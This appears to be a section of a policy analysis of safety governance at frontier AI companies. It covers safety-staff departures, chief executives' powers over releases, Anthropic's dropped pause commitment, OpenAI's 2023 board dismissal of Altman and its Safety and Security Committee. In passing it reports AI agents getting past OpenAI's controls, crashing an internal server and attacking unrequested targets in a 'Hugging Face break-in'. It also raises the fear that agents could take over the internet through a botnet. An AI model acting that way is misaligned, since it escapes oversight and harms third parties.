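A departure is evidence of weak safety work only to the extent that it would have been less likely at a company with sound safety work. Suppose you initially think a company's safety work is equally likely to be weak or sound. If 25% of safety leaders at companies with weak safety work leave for a better job each year, and 20% at companies with sound safety work do, such a departure should raise your estimate that the work is weak from 50% to only about 56%. If a leader instead leaves with a detailed complaint about missing resources, and this happens in 10% of years at companies with weak safety work and 2% at the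 others, your estimate should rise to about 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the content of a complaint matters more than the number of exits.

People without safety duties also leave AI companies often. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in the deal that brought Shazeer back from his own startup (Fortune, 2026). Employees blamed generous offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, burnout and the hope of getting rich when OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google replied that people regularly move between technology companies.

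Dean left in August with three other well-known Google researchers to found a company that automates research. Turner had criticised him for staying despite a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and now praised him for honouring it, while admitting that no public information linked his exit to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean himself said a company that isn't publicly traded could make some decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. When a departure has several possible causes, observers can easily read it as a protest.

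In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published a baseline for retention, estimating that 80% of new employees were still at Anthropic two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, the yearly losses are about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20%. Rapid growth also increases the number of departures, even if each person is no more likely to leave. If a safety team grows from 25 people to 100 and the departure rate stays the same, four times as many people will leave each year.

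OpenAI is the only company for which the public names allow a rough comparison between safety leaders and other senior staff. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists Robinson and 10 other prominent people who left in 2026. Four of the 11 worked on safety, ethics or the effects of AI. The list omits Sandhini Agarwal and Ryan Beiermeister, who also did such work, and Sam Altman's deputy, who didn't. With these three included, six of the 14 departures were from safety and policy.

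If 18% of a group leaves each year, about 14% would leave between January and September. At that rate, six departures would be normal for a group of about 43 senior safety and policy people, and eight would be normal for a group of about 57 other senior staff. OpenAI could easily have 57 other senior executives and researchers, but it is unlikely to have 43 senior people in safety and policy. Its safety leaders therefore probably left at a higher rate than its other leaders in 2026.

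This result isn't strong. SignalFire's figure covers all kinds of employees and predates the departures. Journalists may also notice a departing head of ethics more than a departing head of sales. If safety and policy people made up 10% of OpenAI's senior staff, their departure rate would match everyone else's only if 54 others had left, and only eight are named here. The press could have missed some departures, but probably not 46. Three of the six safety and policy departures came in July, when OpenAI merged safety with research, so one reorganisation may explain several of them. The categories are also debatable, since Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* includes OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, among those who left over safety.

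### The people nobody counts

Most people leave without posting a public letter. Some have serious concerns but keep quiet, which exit agreements at both OpenAI and Anthropic encouraged. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its agreements had included promises not to disparage the company, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns. Others leave for a job they like better. Public cases leave out many people of both kinds, so they don't show what share of leavers were worried.

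Publicity can also make separate departures look connected. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he explained his reasons on September 11. Josh Engels published his own post the next day, three weeks after leaving Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. Coxon may have encouraged them to speak, but he didn't cause them to leave, because both had left before his resignation became famous.

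Robert O'Callahan, a Google DeepMind engineer who worked on tools for designing chips, resigned later that month, partly because he thought AI was progressing too fast and didn't want to help speed it up. He had chosen the date long before because of a backpacking trip and called the timing a coincidence, so his resignation wasn't part of a wave of safety departures.

Benton and Engels are nevertheless the best evidence that some people leave for more than an attractive offer. Both joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Engels enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Benton left Anthropic weeks before it filed to sell shares to the public, although he may have kept equity he had already earned. Strong demand for staff explains why Jumper could move to Anthropic, but not why Engels chose a nonprofit over Anthropic.

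Their reasons still concern the industry more than any single employer. Benton said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety, and that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted companies to report accidents and near-misses and to let outsiders check their safety standards. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai, another researcher who left Google DeepMind, warned that AI might be advancing faster than the research needed to align it.

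The evidence that people leave because of weak safety is strongest at OpenAI, where Jan Leike complained specifically about computing power and later reporting supported his complaint. The suspicion is just as serious at xAI, but the evidence is weaker because most of the critics were anonymous and the named people who left didn't give safety as a reason. Microsoft chose to make its layoffs, so they are better evidence of what the company valued than a resignation would be, but they affected a small part of its responsible AI staff. Ordinary job changes explain most of Google DeepMind's departures outside safety, and may partly explain Sharma's departure.

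### What a departure costs

When a safety leader leaves, the company loses what they knew but didn't write down. For example, the leader may remember that a test of biological skills gave a falsely low score the year before because the model refused to answer. A successor who doesn't know this may trust the next low score. Good records reduce the problem, but fast-moving teams tend to keep poor ones.

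Leaving the post empty also weakens safety oversight. If a company takes six months to find a new safety leader and releases a major model every two months, it will release three models before the post is filled. Colleagues can cover much of the technical work, but an acting head who wants the job permanently has a reason not to annoy the people who will fill it.

Resignations may also reduce opposition within the company. If the people most worried about a launch leave, the remaining employees will be more comfortable with it on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Turner's experience suggests that threatening to resign gives most safety staff little power. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that losing perhaps ten people who were hard to replace would matter. Few safety researchers are as valuable to Google's business as Dean or Shazeer.

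When a safety leader leaves, a rival often gains their expertise, as OpenAI did when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. His move could have made the public safer if OpenAI needed the help more, even though it was bad for Anthropic. Benton and Engels took their knowledge to an organisation that examines several companies, where Engels planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current protections are sufficient. Outside evaluators need people who know where to look for problems, but Benton and Engels can no longer raise doubts with colleagues about a training run before it starts.

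## What does the chief executive decide about safety?

The chief executive can usually choose and remove the safety leader, whatever their title, decide who that person reports to, divide staff and computing power, set release dates, accept the remaining risk and propose new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both used some of these powers to slow work down in 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic under Amodei had dropped its best-known safety promise.

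### The chief executive's powers

Appointments are the chief executive's most visible safety decisions. OpenAI's Sam Altman advertised for a Head of Preparedness himself in December 2025 and announced his choice in February. Removals are harder to trace to one person. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of the same post in 2024 without saying who made the decision.

Elon Musk decided to run xAI on the principle that safety is everyone's job, so the company has no strong safety department to report to him. At OpenAI, the chief research officer announced the merger of safety with research in July 2026, but he could hardly have gone ahead against Altman's wishes.

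Amodei redirected staff to safety and related work in autumn 2026. Anthropic had moved several dozen technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Most of the first group came from reinforcement learning, inference (running finished models) and pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data). OpenAI also redirected staff after the Hugging Face break-in. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A head of safety can ask for more engineers but can't suspend another department's projects to get them.

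Amodei also used his power over release dates. In October he wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the Tech Trenches blog, quotes his account.

OpenAI's rules let Altman, or someone he names, accept the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company doesn't appear to have published such a decision under his name. At Anthropic, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each Risk Report. The company published one in August, so Amodei must have accepted the risks it described, unless the company broke its own policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous.

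Both chief executives can also set about changing the rules, though Amodei needs his board's approval first and Altman doesn't.

A chief executive who uses these powers together rarely has to overrule anyone, because he can largely settle the outcome before testing begins. Suppose he sets a launch date six weeks away and gives the safety team enough computing power for half the tests it wanted. Those tests find nothing alarming, and the safety leader honestly recommends the launch.

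### Sam Altman's words and decisions

Altman advertised for a Head of Preparedness in a post that Rogelberg quotes. He asked for help giving security defenders the best new capabilities while keeping attackers from using them, and working out "how we release biological capabilities". He was describing someone who would make dangerous capabilities safe enough to release. That is a legitimate job, but a candidate could reasonably have concluded that Altman was less interested in someone who would tell him not to release them.

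Altman said in the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", according to Tech Brew. The remark is too vague to prove much, because he may only mean that he finds researchers who worry about human extinction too gloomy, and he could still want safe products. The small share of computing power that the Superalignment team reportedly received is better evidence of his priorities at the time.

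By the autumn Altman sounded quite different. On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". Altman called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*. That day he also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing the work left on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments (*Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026)). This may have been a real sacrifice, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI could have been ready to go public that year.

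Two days later, Altman wrote that AI companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they began. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he also admitted that the industry's older safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, had concentrated on the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development. He said OpenAI now prepared an explicit safety case before each reinforcement learning run that it expected to greatly increase capabilities. But in guidance published later that month, OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration. Altman may have been using the term loosely, but his post made OpenAI's practice sound firmer than its guidance suggested.

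On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

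They suggested setting the thresholds using a combination of other tests and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, while a better model might have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

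Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes several problems with the idea. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until someone settles those points, OpenAI can hardly break the pledge, so it commits Altman to very little.

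OpenAI's actions that year are more informative. It paused training in August and September, the second time at what it called a "real competitive cost", and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It also gave outside evaluators access, though on much narrower terms than "employee-like access" implied. Both pauses came after OpenAI's agents had got past its controls, so they are good evidence that Altman will accept a competitive disadvantage to repair a failure, but weaker evidence that he will do so to prevent one.

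### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a group of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

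Amodei also had to explain why he hadn't supported the pause that others proposed in 2023. Models at that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that the models of 2026 misbehaved in ways researchers could study, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability might greatly reduce the danger. The argument is reasonable, but models become worth studying at about the same time as they become very profitable, so a company that follows it will slow down when doing so is most expensive.

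The three steps of his plan were to place evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Having evaluators inside a company makes it easier to check but doesn't slow it down, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. When a model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making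 later models more capable, though it could still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few weeks earlier, METR had examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back roughly as far as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, because smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

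The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog adds that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26. But a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved a date.

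Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. The rise shows little else, because index funds had to buy the shares the same day.

### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk

Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026, supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His own best-documented decision was to forward Alex Turner's proposal to restrict military uses of Google's models. Turner says nothing came of it. Google made the agreement with the Pentagon, and Hassabis reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis may have wanted the restrictions but lacked the power to impose them, or he may not have pressed very hard for them.

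Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He cited the delay as a reason to think the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He has a point if companies reliably hold back their own dangerous models, but outsiders would need to know what Meta found and fixed before treating one delay as evidence of a reliable habit. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so nobody above him could have ordered the delay or stopped him from ending it early.

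Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't commit to any policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. To do that, a company needs staff who can tell which capabilities are dangerous, and Musk has declined to organise those staff into a separate department. He controls xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and no superior there can make him reconsider.

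### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would need. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which it put into use in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

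Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Its main reason was that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. It also said the capability levels had turned out much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

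The company added that governments had been slow to act and that it might be unable to provide the next safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, mention the further justification that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause.

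Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as people thought, since Anthropic could always revise the policy. The policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

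Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but they think the promise was useful anyway, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have added promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed its most capable models. Still, they became more positive about the change overall, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

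Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to having one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic needs time to match them. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to skimp on safety would be greatest.

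Anthropic kept the old promise while the required safeguards were manageable and replaced it before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop. The company may have been right that stopping unilaterally would do more harm than good, but a safety leader who had counted on the promise would have lost it just as it was becoming important.

### Relying on a founder who cares about safety

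A founder who cares about safety can make the company accept sacrifices that nobody else there could. An RSO who asked for a four-month delay to Mythos would have had to persuade Amodei, the chief executive, who could decide on it himself. Staff and investors also tend to trust founders more than hired managers, which helps when founders ask them to give up revenue.

Such a founder can influence competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few of these conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't easily check this, but very soon after Amodei announced the embedded evaluators, Altman promised to match them.

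But this protection lasts only as long as the founder wants to provide it and has the power to do so. It can end even if his views stay the same, as the February decision showed. Amodei had worried publicly about AI risk for years when his company dropped the promise. He only had to accept that, because of competition, pausing would make the world less safe. A chief executive who cared little about safety could have used the same argument, and an employee would have found it hard to tell which kind they worked for.

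Amodei's delay in November suggests that he was still concerned about safety after the rule was gone. Nothing in the February policy clearly required the delay, and Anthropic was under great commercial pressure, having sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement. But staff can no longer predict what he will do. By the end of 2026, an employee who wanted Anthropic to stop had to hope that Amodei would agree, rather than point to a written condition as they could have in 2025.

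Amodei's broadest assurance has the same limitation. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why he expects to notice if he is wrong. The objection is serious because the people who would have to notice own shares whose value depends on continuing to build AI.

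Amodei doesn't ask the public to rely on founders. In June 2025 he argued that legislation might be needed to keep companies open about their safety work, because their incentives to be open might change as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). In his November essay he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

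A founder like this can do the most good by turning his personal decisions into rules while he still has the power. Amodei could ask Anthropic's board to make the 14-day wait permanent and to set a minimum share of computing power for safety. The board could later remove those rules, just as it could approve ending the promise to pause, but it would have to do so openly, and a successor couldn't let them lapse.

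### Checking priorities from outside

The share of money and computing power that goes to safety would be one of the best measures of a chief executive's priorities, but none of these companies appears to publish it regularly. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, but Axios' report gives no amount. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power from journalists. A published percentage would also need a definition of safety work, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as either that or ordinary product development.

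Staffing figures are a little better. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people would be a major change in a technical workforce of 1,000 but a modest one in a workforce of 10,000. It would also matter less if everyone returned to their old teams in February. A company that wanted credit for such a move could publish the size of its safety teams every six months, using the same definition of safety work each time.

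Outsiders can most easily see missed deadlines. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, so anyone can tell when one is late. It also publishes safety goals and has promised to grade its own progress on them. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it, but it sets the goals and does the grading. At OpenAI, outsiders could see that Astra reached the "Critical" level before the company had published the updated framework it had led them to expect.

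Outsiders can check other promises only with help from people inside the companies. The embedded evaluators could confirm when Anthropic starts pretraining its next model and what it improved in the meantime, if their agreements allow it. But thezvi says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

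METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows how useful such access can be. Anthropic let METR see its data, and METR reached a conclusion that was awkward for Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown. METR made the estimate before he announced the delay, so it can't show whether his new measures work. If METR repeats the exercise in late 2027 and finds that Anthropic's pace has doubled again, it will be hard to believe that Amodei slowed the company much.

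## Who can overrule or remove the chief executive?

OpenAI's directors can dismiss the company's chief executive, and one of their committees can stop a release he wants. Anthropic's directors can also dismiss theirs, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appoints most of them. Google can replace the head of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI control the votes that elect directors, so nobody inside those companies can realistically remove them. Of these companies, only OpenAI's board has publicly tried to remove its chief executive, and he returned within five days.

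### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and a majority of the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, so they didn't have to show that a dismissal would increase profits.

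Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other outside directors had left earlier that year. Sutskever testified in 2025, for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, and that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. His vote gave the three outside directors the majority they needed to remove Altman.

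That autumn, Sutskever sent the outsiders secret memos about Altman and Brockman. He told one director that Altman wasn't "the guy who should have his finger on the button", according to the opening of the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which ephektikoi (2026) reproduces in *Link*. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI #16* that Sutskever had assembled 70 pages of company Slack messages and sent them in a form that would disappear, because he was afraid of Altman. The disappearing format protected him, but it can't have made it easier for the board to show its evidence to others.

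Two executives also took allegations to the board in October and said they couldn't trust Altman, according to Toner's later account in Zeff (2024), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*. Toner herself complained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI has said his ownership of the fund was temporary and gave him no financial interest.

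Toner had also co-written a paper that October that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. She claims that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. But Fortune (2024) reported that the directors were already discussing his future by then, so the quarrel over the paper wasn't the origin of the dismissal. Toner also denied that the dismissal was caused by a secret technical breakthrough called Q*, calling reports of this at the time "totally false" in an interview with Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*.

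### How Altman came back

On Friday, November 17, the board fired Altman on a video call. It announced that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that evening.

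Altman says he meant to accept the decision until others who were fighting it persuaded him to join them. In The New Yorker's account, as quoted by thezvi, he was more active. He flew home to San Francisco that day, set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and spent more than 12 hours a day on calls, according to his phone records. Both versions could be true if he changed his mind within hours. In one call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People who were listening say he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't remember saying it but doesn't deny it.

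Investors had no vote, but they had other ways to put pressure on the board. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and that sale was in doubt without Altman. On Monday, after the board had replaced Murati with another interim chief, Emmett Shear, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. This let OpenAI's staff threaten to leave without risking their careers.

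More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Platformer points out that employees held equity that could be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI succeeded commercially. Many probably also admired Altman, and the board had given them little reason to think it had made the right decision.

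A company lawyer added to the pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner described his approach as an attempt at intimidation. By her account, he argued that the directors would breach their duties if they didn't resign and the company fell apart. Toner thought the mission came first, which was a good argument given OpenAI's unusual legal structure, but it couldn't make anyone stay at the company.

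Late on November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

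The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that the old board acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. He rejoined the board that month. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

When Toner gave her account that May, OpenAI replied that the review had found the decision was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances (Shibu quotes part of the reply). This contradicts her less than it seems to, because she claimed only that the board couldn't believe what Altman told it, not that it had found a dangerous model, and directors in that position can't know whether the company's models are safe.

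Altman testified in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit came to trial, and called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

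A court is another possible route to removing a chief executive. Musk asked the court to remove both Altman and Brockman (Quartz, 2026), but the jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict was about Musk's claims that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it didn't settle whether OpenAI's 2023 directors were right to distrust Altman.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the decision last, because staff threatened to leave and the company couldn't carry out its mission without them. A board in different circumstances could do better. The 2023 directors never explained their decision, Microsoft was ready to hire everyone who left, and employees were about to receive money from a share sale. A board that could show employees evidence of a concealed safety failure might keep many more of them.

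Still, directors are much less likely to lose the company by delaying a model than by dismissing a founder. A delay leaves the chief executive in his job, so unhappy staff have no dismissed founder to follow.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, less than two weeks after the company dissolved the Superalignment team. According to OpenAI (2024), Taylor chaired the committee, and the other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) observed that Altman's role on the committee could attract scrutiny because Jan Leike had just accused the company of neglecting safety.

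Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined the committee in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. In September 2024, OpenAI made Kolter the chair and took Altman off the committee. It also gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

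The committee has used that authority. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to a transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. He said the committee's requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company.

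Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that someone other than the chief executive can delay a release at OpenAI. But nobody has said which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether Altman had wanted to launch the models sooner. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

He testified in May 2026, so both delays came before that summer's Hugging Face break-in and before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have been involved in the cancellation, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes only the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and doesn't mention the committee.

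The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano was joining the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will keep out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. D'Angelo is still a member of the SSC. Nakasone and Seligman probably are too, since both were on the committee in 2024 and remained directors in mid-2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a full list of members since Christiano joined.

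### What the attorneys general added

When OpenAI restructured on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

The most relevant concession strengthens the SSC, which remains a committee of the Foundation's board. According to the text quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the SSC can order safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch, so someone who objects to a release no longer has to prove that the model breaks the Preparedness Framework. That framework lets the board reverse decisions, but OpenAI hasn't updated it to mention the SSC's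 newer power.

The company's directors must also base safety and security decisions only on the mission, not on shareholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair can't sit on the company's board. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. If the Foundation's directors released a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could take them to court, though they don't appear to have done so.

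The extent of the SSC's power is harder to determine because the September 2024 document that defines its scope isn't public. Not For Private Gain also raises concerns about the Foundation's finances. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives the people judging a release some reason to prefer speed. They must ignore shareholders' interests when they act for the company, but the Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with OpenAI's.

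The committee also depends on what the company tells it, and its power to halt a release is of little help if it hears of a problem only after a model has escaped. According to Not For Private Gain's 2026 update, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, days before the attack on Hugging Face. It isn't known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings.

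### Could OpenAI's board dismiss Altman today?

The company's board could still dismiss Altman. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so it could replace any who refused to dismiss him. But the Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members.

If nobody has left, the Foundation's board has 11 members, based on the list of directors published in June 2026 and the appointments announced since. Nine of them, including Altman, also vote on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend that board only as observers. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation describes his place on the company's board as non-voting. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so Kolter and Christiano would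 need the support of at least four directors who vote on both boards.

Christiano's appointment seems to meet a deadline in the agreements. By late October 2026, OpenAI needed a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain objects that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A customer may want a reliable product more than a fast release, but will probably be reluctant to challenge its supplier's chief executive.

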